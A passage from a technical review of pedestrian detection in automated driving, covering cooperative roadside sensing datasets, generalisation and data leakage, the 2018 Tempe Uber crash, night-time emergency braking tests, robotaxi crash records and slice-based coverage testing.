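IoU = (w − s) ÷ (w + s)

A sideways error of 30 centimetres reduces the IoU of a pedestrian box 0.6 metres wide to 0.33, so the detection no longer counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5. The same error reduces the IoU of a car box 1.8 metres wide only to 0.71. At the 0.5 threshold, a pedestrian box can be off by at most 20 centimetres and a car box by at most 60.

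A delay has a different effect because it displaces only moving objects, and a car in traffic moves much further than a pedestrian. But the car is longer, which makes up for much of the difference. The table assumes a person walking at 1.4 metres a second and a 4.5-metre car driving forwards at 50 km/h.

| Error | Pedestrian's shift | Pedestrian's IoU | Car's shift | Car's IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
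| 15 cm sideways misalignment | 0.15 m | 0.60 | 0.15 m | 0.85 |
| 30 cm sideways misalignment | 0.30 m | 0.33 | 0.30 m | 0.71 |
| 100 ms delay | 0.14 m | 0.62 | 1.39 m | 0.53 |
| 200 ms delay | 0.28 m | 0.36 | 2.78 m | 0.24 |

Misalignment is mainly a problem for detecting pedestrians, while delay is somewhat worse for fast vehicles. Software can correct part of a delay by estimating how each object is moving, but this doesn't correct an unknown alignment error, which affects people standing still as much as people walking.

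Errors of this size occur even in carefully made datasets. *Mixed Signals*, which matches each car's lidar scans to a detailed map, reports a maximum error of 15 centimetres in position and 0.4 degrees in heading. At 50 metres, a heading error of 0.4 degrees moves a box sideways by another 35 centimetres. Chandra Sekaran and colleagues located their cars to within about a centimetre, but their lidars scan the same object at slightly different times, which they estimate can separate two views of a vehicle moving at 50 km/h by up to 70 centimetres. A person walking would move about 7 centimetres in the same time.

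In late fusion, if a misplaced box leaves too little overlap between the car's box and the pole's box, the software may treat one pedestrian as two and report a false alarm. In early fusion, the two sets of laser points don't line up, and a person can look 50% wider than they are.

*ViCo3D* reports that late fusion on DAIR-V2X raised vehicle AP from 72.3 to 79.2 at an IoU of 0.3 but lowered it from 59.9 to 49.9 at 0.7, which the paper attributes to position errors. A car-sized box can be off by 32 centimetres sideways and still reach an IoU of 0.7, more than the 20 centimetres allowed for a pedestrian at 0.5. Position errors large enough to lower the vehicle score at 0.7 could therefore easily lower a pedestrian score at 0.5 too.

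Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found similar results in simulated tests, reported in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*. They counted how often sharing data spoiled a detection that the car had already made correctly. Sharing made the car lose a vehicle completely at most 0.1 times per frame. It more often moved the box too far for the detection to count as correct, up to once per frame for lidar systems and twice for camera systems. The tests included only vehicles, and a smaller shift would be enough to spoil a pedestrian detection.

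Where2comm probably did so badly on pedestrians in Sydney less because of misalignment than because its features are too coarse to place a small box precisely. Early fusion used the same imperfectly aligned point clouds, yet its pedestrian AP fell only from 69 to 61 when the required IoU rose from 0.3 to 0.5, while where2comm's fell from 36 to 16 and F-Cooper's from 70 to 40. Where2comm also sends only the areas that the sender's network scores as informative, so it may leave out a person who reflected only a few laser points.

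### What happens at an unfamiliar intersection

A detector tested at the intersection where it was trained has already seen the buildings, kerbs and crossings, and often the same kinds of movement. Chandra Sekaran and colleagues measured how much this matters using 34 sequences of 20 seconds each, chosen from eight hours of recordings in Ingolstadt. The sequences covered three intersections, each with two cars and two or three sensor poles. They trained CoBEVT, a model that shares features, once with training and test sequences from all three intersections, and once with every sequence from one intersection held out for testing.

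| Test location | Pedestrian AP, IoU 0.3 | Pedestrian AP, IoU 0.5 | Vehicle AP, IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known intersections | 21.8 | 13.1 | 68.7 |
| Intersection 1, unseen | 10.8 | 7.4 | 59.1 |
| Intersection 2, unseen | 10.2 | 6.0 | 40.2 |
| Intersection 3, unseen | 5.7 | 3.3 | 46.0 |

On average, the pedestrian score fell by 57% at an unseen intersection and the vehicle score by 30%. Loosening the overlap rule to 0.3 hardly changed the relative loss for pedestrians, so imprecise boxes are not the main cause. Leaving out an intersection probably left fewer sequences to train on, which may explain part of the drop. The intersections also differ in difficulty, with 78 to 129 labelled objects per frame.

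Sharing still helped at the unseen third intersection, where attentive fusion, the best of seven sharing methods, raised pedestrian AP from 0.7 to 4.6. That is still far too low to be useful. Late fusion, which had helped every car in Sydney, reached only 0.8 and cut the vehicle score from 40.9 to 24.6. Chandra Sekaran and colleagues attribute late fusion's weak results to difficulty matching the lists of objects from different participants.

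Pedestrian scores were low even at known intersections. The test area extends 100 metres in each direction along one axis, compared with 51 metres in Sydney, and distant people return few laser points. The two datasets also differ in their sensors and streets, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

Many benchmarks make the test easier still by splitting their data frame by frame. Each frame goes into the training, validation or test set separately, even if the next frame, recorded a tenth of a second later, goes into another set. In that time a pedestrian walks 14 centimetres. If 80% of frames are in the training set at random, the chance that at least one of a test frame's two neighbours is among them is:

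1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%

When a dataset is split frame by frame, frames from the same sequence can end up in both the training and test sets. A detector can then score well by memorizing scenes, a problem called data leakage. Chandra Sekaran and colleagues name V2X-Real and the German dataset TUMTraf V2X among those with frame-wise splits. Keeping whole sequences together, as Mixed Signals does, prevents this kind of leakage, but the detector is still tested at intersections it was trained on. Testing it at new ones requires splitting the data by intersection.

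The Ingolstadt results show the difference between splitting by sequence and splitting by intersection, but not how much a frame-wise split would add to that difference, because the team did not run one.

### Snow, mobile networks and a roundabout

CoInfra covers the widest range of weather among these datasets, with sun, rain, heavy snow and freezing rain. Ning and colleagues mounted sensor units with lidars and cameras 7.5 metres up on street-light poles, and the dataset uses eight of these units around a roundabout. In their main detection test, the units share data with each other and no car takes part. The table shows AP for pedestrians and cyclists together, at an IoU of 0.5.

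| Sensors and fusion | All weather | Sun | Heavy snow | At crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar and cameras, early | 61.8 | 65.4 | 58.5 | 72.6 |
| Lidar and cameras, late | 34.4 | 37.3 | 32.6 | 57.2 |
| Lidar only, early | 61.5 | 65.7 | 57.1 | 72.0 |
| Lidar only, late | 12.8 | 12.0 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| Cameras only, early | 40.4 | 44.7 | 35.6 | 48.3 |

A single unit gets an average of 11 laser points from a person, which is often too few to recognise the person. Together, the units get 20. Combining the data before detection helped far more than merging the detected boxes afterwards. Heavy snow lowered the best method's pedestrian score by about a tenth, while its score for cars and trucks stayed at 99.6.

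The absolute scores probably overstate performance at a new site, because Ning and colleagues divided the data at random by moment in time. The effect of snow is also uncertain, since different people were out on snowy days. Freezing rain may be worse than snow, because ice on the sensors blurred the camera images and blocked some of the laser beams, but there is no separate score for freezing rain.

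In tests over a commercial 5G network, messages containing only bounding boxes took an average of 24 milliseconds to reach a central server, and cropped point clouds took 44. When the units sent compressed camera images, the average rose to 2.2 seconds and 64% of the messages never arrived. Weather made little difference to these results.

Detection on the pole takes another 52 milliseconds, so a bounding box reaches the server about 76 milliseconds after the sensors record the scene. A pedestrian walks 11 centimetres in that time, which leaves an IoU of 0.70 between the box and the pedestrian's new position. Sending the message from the server to the car adds more delay, but under normal conditions delay should not be the main obstacle to detecting pedestrians. Guo and colleagues found cooperative driving systems fragile when they simulated communication problems, but they used delays of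 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, so their results are better evidence about a failing network than a normal one.

Ning and colleagues drove an automated shuttle through the roundabout and measured how many of the people around it the sensors could pick up. They counted a person as observable if at least 10 laser points fell inside that person's labelled box. The last two columns show how often all relevant people were observable at once.

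| Situation | Person observable, shuttle alone | With roadside data | Everyone observable, shuttle alone | With roadside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle entering, person crossing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shuttle entering, person waiting | 98.3% | 100% | 96.3% | 100% |
| Shuttle in the roundabout, person crossing | 80.5% | 99.7% | 75.8% | 99.6% |
| Shuttle in the roundabout, person waiting | 45.2% | 90.1% | 33.0% | 85.9% |
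| Anyone within 30 m | 66.0% | 89.9% | 42.7% | 77.3% |

The roadside sensors added almost nothing while the shuttle was approaching the roundabout, because it already had a clear view. Once the shuttle was inside, they doubled the share of waiting pedestrians that could be observed. A car may need roadside data only at certain points on its route, and an average over all positions would hide this.

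This test is the best real-world evidence that roadside sensors fill a car's blind spots for pedestrians, though it probably overstates the benefit somewhat. Annotators drew the boxes from the roadside data, so the count leaves out anyone visible only to the shuttle. The test measures laser points, not successful detections, and took place only in clear weather. It also combines point clouds from eight poles, probably many more than most junctions have.

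### Simulated crashes

*CarlaNCAP* tests whether a car would stop in time, which detection scores don't measure. It uses a simulator with 12 roadside cameras about 7 metres above a junction. A crash counts as avoided if a camera-based detector finds the person in three consecutive frames early enough for emergency braking. The table shows the share of crashes avoided over a range of car speeds.

| Scenario | Car alone | Best single roadside unit |
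|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian emerges from behind parked cars | 66% | 100% |
| Child emerges from behind parked cars | About 60% | 75% |
| Pedestrian crosses as the car turns | About 25% | 75% |
| Pedestrian walks ahead in the same lane | 100% | 60% |
| Cyclist crosses as the car turns | 33% | 25% |

Roadside cameras helped most when something blocked the car's view. In the parked-car scenario, the car detected the pedestrian in only 14% of frames, while at least one roadside unit did so in 99%. When the pedestrian was in plain view ahead, the car avoided every crash without help. In the turning scenarios with cyclists, single roadside units did worse than the car because they pointed at the approach roads and the middle of the junction, away from where the paths crossed. All 12 units combined did only as well as the car.

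Where the cameras point can matter more than how many there are. In the parked-car scenario, four of the 12 cameras prevented no crashes, while two others each prevented all of them. Results varied more between sets of runs when a cyclist emerged from behind a wall. In one set, two cameras each prevented every crash on their own. In a later set, no single camera prevented more than 31%, although all 12 together prevented about 95%.

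The simulation assumes that detection and communication together take 25 milliseconds, about a third of the 76 milliseconds that CoInfra's units needed just to reach the server. At 60 km/h, a car travels about 85 centimetres in the extra time. That can determine whether it hits a pedestrian in a close case, but it is small compared with a braking distance of 18 metres.

A bigger concern is that the simulator probably makes night-time detection too easy. Darkness changed the simulated results by less than three percentage points in most cases, and rain had almost no effect on the pedestrian scenarios. In Li and colleagues' tests on real images, however, detectors missed twice as many adults at night as by day. The simulation's street lamps and headlights may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. The simulated crash rates are therefore better for comparing camera positions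 than for predicting how many lives a roadside system would save.

### How strong is the case for roadside sensors?

The case for sharing roadside data is strongest when the car has no line of sight to the pedestrian, which more training data can't fix. The shuttle test and the simulated crashes both show large gains in these situations.

AP may also understate how useful a roadside warning is. A box 30 centimetres out of place fails the usual overlap rule, but the car can still use it to detect that someone is about to step into the road. For emergency braking, an early approximate position can be more useful than an exact one half a second later. This argument is limited, because pedestrian AP in Ingolstadt remained very low even at an IoU of 0.3. False alarms matter too, since braking for people who aren't there creates a new danger, and *CarlaNCAP* doesn't report how often that would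 happen.

The drop at unfamiliar intersections is less of a problem for a roadside unit, because it stays in one place and its operator can train it on recordings from its own junction. The score at known intersections is a reasonable guide to the unit's performance, provided the test uses people and days that were not in the training data. But someone has to record and label data for each junction, and the car's half of the system still has to work at junctions it has never visited and with roadside units from other manufacturers.

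It is much less clear how a car and a roadside pole should share data. Late fusion helped pedestrian detection in Sydney, did almost nothing in Ingolstadt, and scored far below early fusion in Waterloo. Early fusion did well in two of the three places but requires sending more data. Cropped point clouds may be a workable compromise, since CoInfra's network delivered them quickly and without losses, but Ning and colleagues have not yet tested that option in their live system.

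DAIR-V2X could help measure how much roadside sensors improve detection of pedestrians hidden from the car. Because the dataset labels the vehicle and roadside views separately, a researcher could find the pedestrians labeled only in the roadside data and count how many a detector using both views finds. The dataset covers 28 intersections, so the researcher could also test the detector at intersections left out of its training.

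## Do these gaps affect cars on public roads?

Most of the evidence so far comes from research models tested on recorded data. It takes four steps to get from there to the claim that cars on the street have the same weaknesses:

1. Public datasets contain few children, wheelchair users and night-time pedestrians. Counts of the images and labels show this directly.
2. Research detectors miss children more often than adults, and miss more people of every age at night. Tests show this too, but they don't show that gaps in the data are the main cause.
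3. Commercial systems resemble these research detectors. The public evidence for this is thin.
4. Commercial cars therefore miss the same people. Only tests and crash records of real cars can confirm this.

### Are commercial systems built on the same software?

Jie Zhang, one of Li's co-authors, argues for the third step in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), a King's College London press release about the first version of their study. Zhang acknowledges that carmakers don't release details of their pedestrian detection software, but is "quite sure" that it has the same biases because it is "usually built upon the same open-source systems we used in our research".

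The press release gives no evidence for the word "usually", and outsiders can hardly check it if carmakers keep the details secret. Li and colleagues give one example in their revised paper. Apollo, Baidu's driving platform, uses detectors from the YOLO series, and one of the eight detectors they tested, YOLOX, extends that series.

However, two companies could start from the same open-source network design and end up with detectors that miss different people. A new YOLO network cannot recognise people until someone trains it, and the people it then misses depend partly on the training images, as Khoshkdahan and colleagues found when they gave one YOLO model extra training.

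Results from research detectors can also change. The press release reported a bias against dark-skinned pedestrians and attributed it to a shortage of them in the training images, but the revised paper reports almost no difference on average. Anyone who assumed in 2023 that commercial cars shared this bias was relying on a result that the researchers no longer report.

The age gap is more likely to carry over to cars on public roads, even if they use different software. Its likely cause is that children look smaller than adults at the same distance, which is true for any camera.

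### What protections does a commercial car add?

Companies can train on recordings from their own fleets. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, that is about 13.6 million hours, compared with 1,111 hours in BDD100K and 11.3 in Waymo's public perception dataset. A fleet that drives this much must pass many wheelchair users, but the recordings help a detector only if the company keeps them and then finds and labels the relevant moments.

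Companies publish little about the data they train on. Waymo and NVIDIA have released datasets for researchers, but we can't tell from these what data the companies used to train their own products. Nexar has been more open about its collision predictor, publishing the number of labelled training videos and a separate score for pedestrians. However, that product warns drivers rather than driving the car.

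Many self-driving cars also have lidar and radar, which work in the dark and measure distance directly. Even with cameras alone, a car has many chances to detect someone as it approaches. The research detectors missed 44% of children in single images on average. If each new image were an independent chance, the probability of missing a child five times in a row would be:

0.44⁵ ≈ 1.6%

But successive images are not independent. If a detector misses a child because a dark coat blends into a hedge, it will probably miss the same child a tenth of a second later. The true figure therefore lies between 1.6% and 44%, and a test on single images can't narrow that range.

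A car can also have a safety layer that brakes for any solid object in the car's path, or moving into it, even if the detector can't tell what the object is. This would protect a wheelchair user whom the detector has never learned to recognise. The difficulty is false alarms, because a car that brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag can cause a crash behind it.

### The Tempe crash

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows how these protections can fail even after the sensors have detected a person. A test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street-lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. Li and colleagues mention the crash at the start of their paper as a reminder that software errors are dangerous.

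According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and none of them malfunctioned. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The software kept tracking her until the crash, but its interpretation changed repeatedly.

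| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's path |
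| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software in the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 never classified her as a pedestrian. A gap in the training data could have contributed, since someone walking beside a bicycle looks like neither a typical pedestrian nor a typical cyclist. But the NTSB does not list training data in its probable cause or contributing factors, so the crash is not evidence of a dataset failure.

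The software's design made the classification errors much more dangerous. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the woman's previous positions, which showed that she was moving across the road. It treated objects labelled "other" as stationary. It assumed no destination for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it could still have predicted from her speed that she would cross.

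The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 72 km/h needs about 42 metres to stop under those limits. The car was about 50 metres away when the lidar first classified the woman as a bicycle, so it could have stopped if the software had predicted that she would keep crossing.

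When the software detected an emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking. By the end of the pause, the car was about 4 metres from her. The software was designed to then brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the crash entirely. Braking could no longer do that, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It hit her at about 63 km/h. Uber had also deactivated the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking.

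The safety driver was the last protection. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was that the driver, distracted by a phone, failed to watch the road. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the impact. The NTSB said Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers, weak state oversight, and the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross there also contributed.

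After the crash, Uber made several changes that don't depend on recognising pedestrians more accurately. Its software now keeps an object's tracking history when the object's label changes, and brakes as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's software was driving.

### How ordinary cars do at night

Many ordinary cars have pedestrian automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes if the car is about to hit someone and the driver hasn't reacted. These systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but make almost no difference on dark roads, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). Nearly three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in the dark.

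Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 SUVs on a track at night. Each drove at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing at a crosswalk. The researchers varied the dummy's clothing and the crosswalk lighting, up to the 20 lux that US federal guidance recommends. The Subaru Forester stopped in time in all but one of its 53 trials. In that trial, the dummy wore reflective strips, and the car still slowed by more than 80%.

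The table shows how much speed the other two cars, a Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5, lost before reaching the dummy. A figure of 100% would mean the car stopped in time. The cars used low beams except where the table lists high beams.

| Dummy's clothing | Honda, unlit | Honda, 10 lux | Honda, 20 lux | Mazda, unlit | Mazda, 10 lux | Mazda, 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 9% | 39% | 30% | 31% | 84% |
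| Black, high beams | 40% | – | – | 68% | – | – |
| White | 0% | 95% | 62% | 38% | 33% | 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its trials and the Mazda in 88%. Each figure in the table averages at most six trials, so small differences mean little.

The high-beam results help distinguish the effects of poor light from those of missing training data. Switching from low to high beams doesn't change the software, but it increased the Honda's speed reduction from zero to 40% and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%. Darkness must therefore cause part of the problem. But the Subaru stopped in time even with low beams and no other lighting, so its sensors were receiving enough information to detect the dummy.

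Reflective clothing sends more light back to the car, so a lack of light can't explain the results with it. Reflective strips on the limbs and joints help human drivers recognise a walking person, but the Honda and Mazda never slowed for a dummy wearing them. Kidd and Spivey suggest that these systems may have processed the strips as separate pieces rather than as one human figure. They conclude that either the hardware is inadequate or the software handles variations in people's appearance poorly.

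People wearing reflective strips may have been rare in the training data, but nobody outside the companies can check. Camera settings could also be responsible if the strips were bright enough to wash out part of the image. Radar did not solve the problem. Two of the three cars had it, so at least one of the two that kept hitting the dummy was equipped with radar.

The strips resembled those on road workers' clothing, but road workers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow rather than black, so the results don't show that these cars would fail to brake for a road worker. The study also used no child dummy, so it didn't test whether the age gap in research detectors exists in these cars.

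Safety tests can also have coverage gaps. In IIHS's standard test, adult and child dummies all wear a black shirt and blue trousers. The Honda had earned the second-highest rating in the night version of that test, yet it did not slow for a dummy in a reflective jacket. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may lead companies to design their systems too narrowly, and they recommend testing with more kinds of clothing.

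Ratings seem to put pressure on carmakers. In IIHS's first night-time tests (*Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*), the worst vehicles barely slowed or did not slow at all in several scenarios, even with high beams. IIHS has since given night-time performance more weight in its ratings and reports that carmakers are working on the problem. Euro NCAP's tests include adults and children who emerge from behind parked cars, the scenarios that *CarlaNCAP* recreated in simulation.

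### The US braking rule

In May 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a rule that would make automatic emergency braking compulsory on almost all new cars and light trucks. Cars must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake automatically for them at up to 45 miles an hour (72 km/h), according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. In one of the rule's tests, a pedestrian crosses from behind an obstruction, a scenario that NHTSA corrected in November 2024 (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024).

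The carmakers' trade association argued that the rule would frustrate drivers and raise prices without really improving safety, and challenged it in court in January 2025. The court paused the case the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. Its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, says the delay would give carmakers time to fix technical problems. The proposal is open for public comment, so the 2029 deadline still applies. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the change "an unnecessary delay" that endangers everyone on the road.

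NHTSA bases its case partly on preliminary tests in which 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The Subaru's success does not contradict these results, because Kidd and Spivey tested it at only 40 km/h. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a car needs more than three times as much room to stop from 72 km/h as from 40 km/h.

NHTSA's tests are evidence that current cars still struggle in the dark, whatever their makers trained them on, but they don't show whether a shortage of night images is the cause. The government's consumer ratings won't cover pedestrian braking until the 2027 models, a year later than planned (Federal Register, 2025).

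### Robotaxi crash records

Waymo reports that its robotaxis were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 82% fewer. That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. The figures count crashes regardless of fault and cover driving in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco up to June 2026.

*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the reductions are greater for pedestrians and cyclists than for injury crashes overall. An earlier Waymo paper, covering 56.7 million miles, found that the company's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists.

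These comparisons come from the company itself. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, also points out that crash data for driverless cars is much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. An independent IIHS analysis in July 2026 also favoured Waymo. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

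Austin was the only one of the four areas in the IIHS study where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). But the rate of 1.28 implies only about 64 Waymo crashes across all four areas, so the result for a single city may depend on a few crashes. Sixty-four crashes are also too few to compare different groups of pedestrians.

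Waymo's record is strong evidence that gaps in public datasets don't necessarily make driverless cars dangerous to pedestrians. Waymo's detectors could still have gaps, because a crash rate reflects the whole system, including how fast and how cautiously the car drives. A car that slows near parked vehicles can avoid hitting a child even if it detects the child late.

As with miss rates, the average can also hide a group that does much worse. Suppose wheelchair users account for 5% of the pedestrians whom human drivers injure, and a robotaxi is no safer for them than a human driver. If it injures 97% fewer of all other pedestrians, the overall reduction is still 92%:

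0.05 × 0% + 0.95 × 97% ≈ 92%

The 5% is only an illustration, and the true share may be much smaller. The headline figures do not report children, wheelchair users or people hit at night separately. A robotaxi could detect children less reliably than adults and still be safer than a human driver for both groups.

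## How can the gaps be found and filled?

Overall scores and crash records both hide small groups of pedestrians, so developers have to look for coverage gaps deliberately. The usual method is slice testing:

1. List the people, conditions and places that the car will meet.
2. Count the labelled examples of each in the dataset.
3. Score the detector on each slice separately.

If a slice has few examples, nobody yet knows how well the detector works there, even if its score is good. If the score is poor despite many examples, more images of the same kind will probably help little, and a sharper camera or another sensor may help more.

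Developers also have to check combinations of conditions. In 2024 tests by Katare and colleagues, a small network called ResNet18 had an IoU for pedestrians of 86.1 in normal conditions and 78.5 at night. For cyclists, the IoU fell from 53.6 to 8.3. Separate scores for cyclists and for night would each show only part of this drop.

Combining conditions quickly leaves very few examples. Suppose 20% of the people in a dataset appear at night, 10% are mostly hidden and 1% are children. If these conditions are independent, mostly hidden children at night make up 0.02% of the people, or two in every 10,000. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, too many to test properly, so developers have to decide which ones matter most.

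### RISC, a method for choosing what to test

Hüger (2026), who works at Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, proposes a way to make that choice in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*. The method, Risk-Informed Slice Coverage, starts by asking a general-purpose AI model for conditions that engineers might overlook. Hüger asked GPT-5.5 Thinking for 15 to 25 risky conditions for detecting pedestrians in German cities, then reviewed the list and kept six that simple software could recognise. A slice for people at crosswalks was dropped because the available signals could not identify it reliably.

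Each slice has a weight that reflects four judgements:

weight ∝ severity × exposure × overreliance ÷ detectability

Severity is the harm a missed pedestrian could suffer, and exposure is how often the condition occurs. Overreliance is the risk that good average results lead people to trust the detector too much. Detectability is how easy pedestrians are to find. The weights come from engineering judgement, not from crash data.

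A frame's risk score is the sum of the weights of its slices. A frame with a small pedestrian beside a parked car, for example, scores 0.15 + 0.23 = 0.38. Hüger scored 1,000 frames from the Zenseact Open Dataset and selected the 200 highest-scoring ones.

| Slice | Signal | Weight | Share of all 1,000 frames | Share of the 200 selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person near or behind a vehicle | Person's box close to a vehicle's box or overlapping it | 0.23 | 12.2% | 61.0% |
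| Night or low light | Low brightness, many dark pixels | 0.19 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Small or distant person | Small person box | 0.15 | 24.9% | 83.0% |
| Glare | Many bright pixels, high contrast | 0.11 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Crowd | Number of people detected | 0.08 | 2.6% | 12.5% |
| Motion blur | Low sharpness | 0.05 | 10.0% | 10.5% |

Hüger then checked a small detector, YOLOv8n, against the human labels. A frame counted as a "critical failure" if the detector missed at least one pedestrian and the frame belonged to at least one slice. Critical failures made up 34.0% of 200 randomly chosen frames, 35.0% of 200 frames chosen by a simple hand-written rule, and 98.5% of the frames RISC selected.

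Most of that increase follows from the definition. Only 366 of the 1,000 frames belonged to any slice, so a random sample could score at most about 37% on average. The random sample's 34.0% implies that the detector missed someone in roughly 93% of the frames in a slice. Picking 200 of those 366 frames at random would have scored about 93% without any weights, so the ranking added only about five points.

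The detector also missed a smaller share of pedestrians in the selected frames (87.3%) than in the random sample (95.5%). Three of the six signals depend on the detector's own boxes, so a frame in which it finds nobody can't enter the slices for small, crowded or partly hidden people. Those frames may contain the worst failures. Hüger acknowledges that the signals and the detector can fail in the same way. Using human labels, lidar or a second detector to assign the slices would reduce this problem.

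The detector missed 95.5% of pedestrians, probably in part because the software shrank the images. The dataset's 8-megapixel images are about six times as wide as the detector's 640-pixel input, so a person 60 pixels tall shrinks to about 10. Failures are easy to find in a detector this weak, so a stronger one would test the method better.

RISC also selected few frames from the rarest conditions. Only two of the 1,000 frames counted as night, and RISC selected both. It selected none of the three glare frames. A frame with only glare scores 0.11, and at least 249 frames scored 0.15 or more, so such a frame could not reach the top 200. Hüger suggests reserving some places for each slice, which would prevent this.

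The most useful part of RISC may be its reporting rule, under which developers publish every result but state which slices have too few examples to support a conclusion. A BDD100K score for fog, for example, would carry a warning that it comes from 13 validation images.

### What standards and the law require

Two international documents call for this kind of analysis by carmakers. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a working detector fails to recognise a wheelchair user. It classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to reduce the risk in the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies to AI in road vehicles. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers should derive dataset requirements from the system's safety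 requirements, look for shortcomings in the data, and keep checking the data as the system changes. Neither document sets a minimum number of children or night-time pedestrians in a dataset.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) sets more specific rules for data. The data for a high-risk AI system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must suit the places and groups of people the system is meant for, and developers must identify gaps and decide how to address them.

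Article 10 does not apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves them under the EU's separate vehicle-approval laws. The Act only requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rules under those laws. Article 10 could apply to roadside detectors, however, because the Act lists AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic as high-risk.

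### Filming the missing people

The most direct way to fill a gap is to record more of the people who are missing. For the PMMA dataset, Liu and colleagues filmed volunteers with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes in a car park at Polytechnique Montréal, using a camera on a 4-metre pole. The three videos total 35 minutes and provided more than 28,000 labelled images.

The team trained seven detectors on the images. The table shows AP at an IoU of 0.5 for two of the best.

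| Person | YOLOX | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Seated in a wheelchair pushed by someone else | 97.6 | 97.3 |
| Alone in a wheelchair | 88.9 | 86.4 |
| Resting with a walker | 79.5 | 77.7 |
| Walking with a walker | 46.9 | 71.6 |
| Pushing an empty wheelchair | 39.5 | 61.3 |
| Without a mobility aid | 66.2 | 61.3 |
| With a cane | 16.2 | 16.6 |

A cane is thin and hard to see, and the detectors often labelled its user as an ordinary pedestrian, so the low score for cane users does not mean that the detectors missed them. A car that makes this mistake can still brake, but it may overestimate how fast the person can cross. Scoring all nine categories as a single "person" category would show how many people the detectors missed entirely.

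PMMA has many images but few people. Its two test clips contain 77,462 boxes that belong to 52 tracks, or nearly 1,500 boxes per track. Each pushed wheelchair counts as three tracks (the pair, the pusher and the seated person), so the clips show fewer than 52 people. The volunteers were graduate students acting out the scenes, and none normally used a mobility aid. Someone who uses a wheelchair every day may sit, turn and cross a road differently. All three recordings took place on the same day, and part of the test data comes from a video that the detectors had trained on.

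PMMA's use for cars is limited because its camera filmed people from 4 metres up, whereas a dashcam films them from about eye level. The images better match the view from roadside sensors such as those in DAIR-V2X, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether they improve detection from the roadside or from a car.

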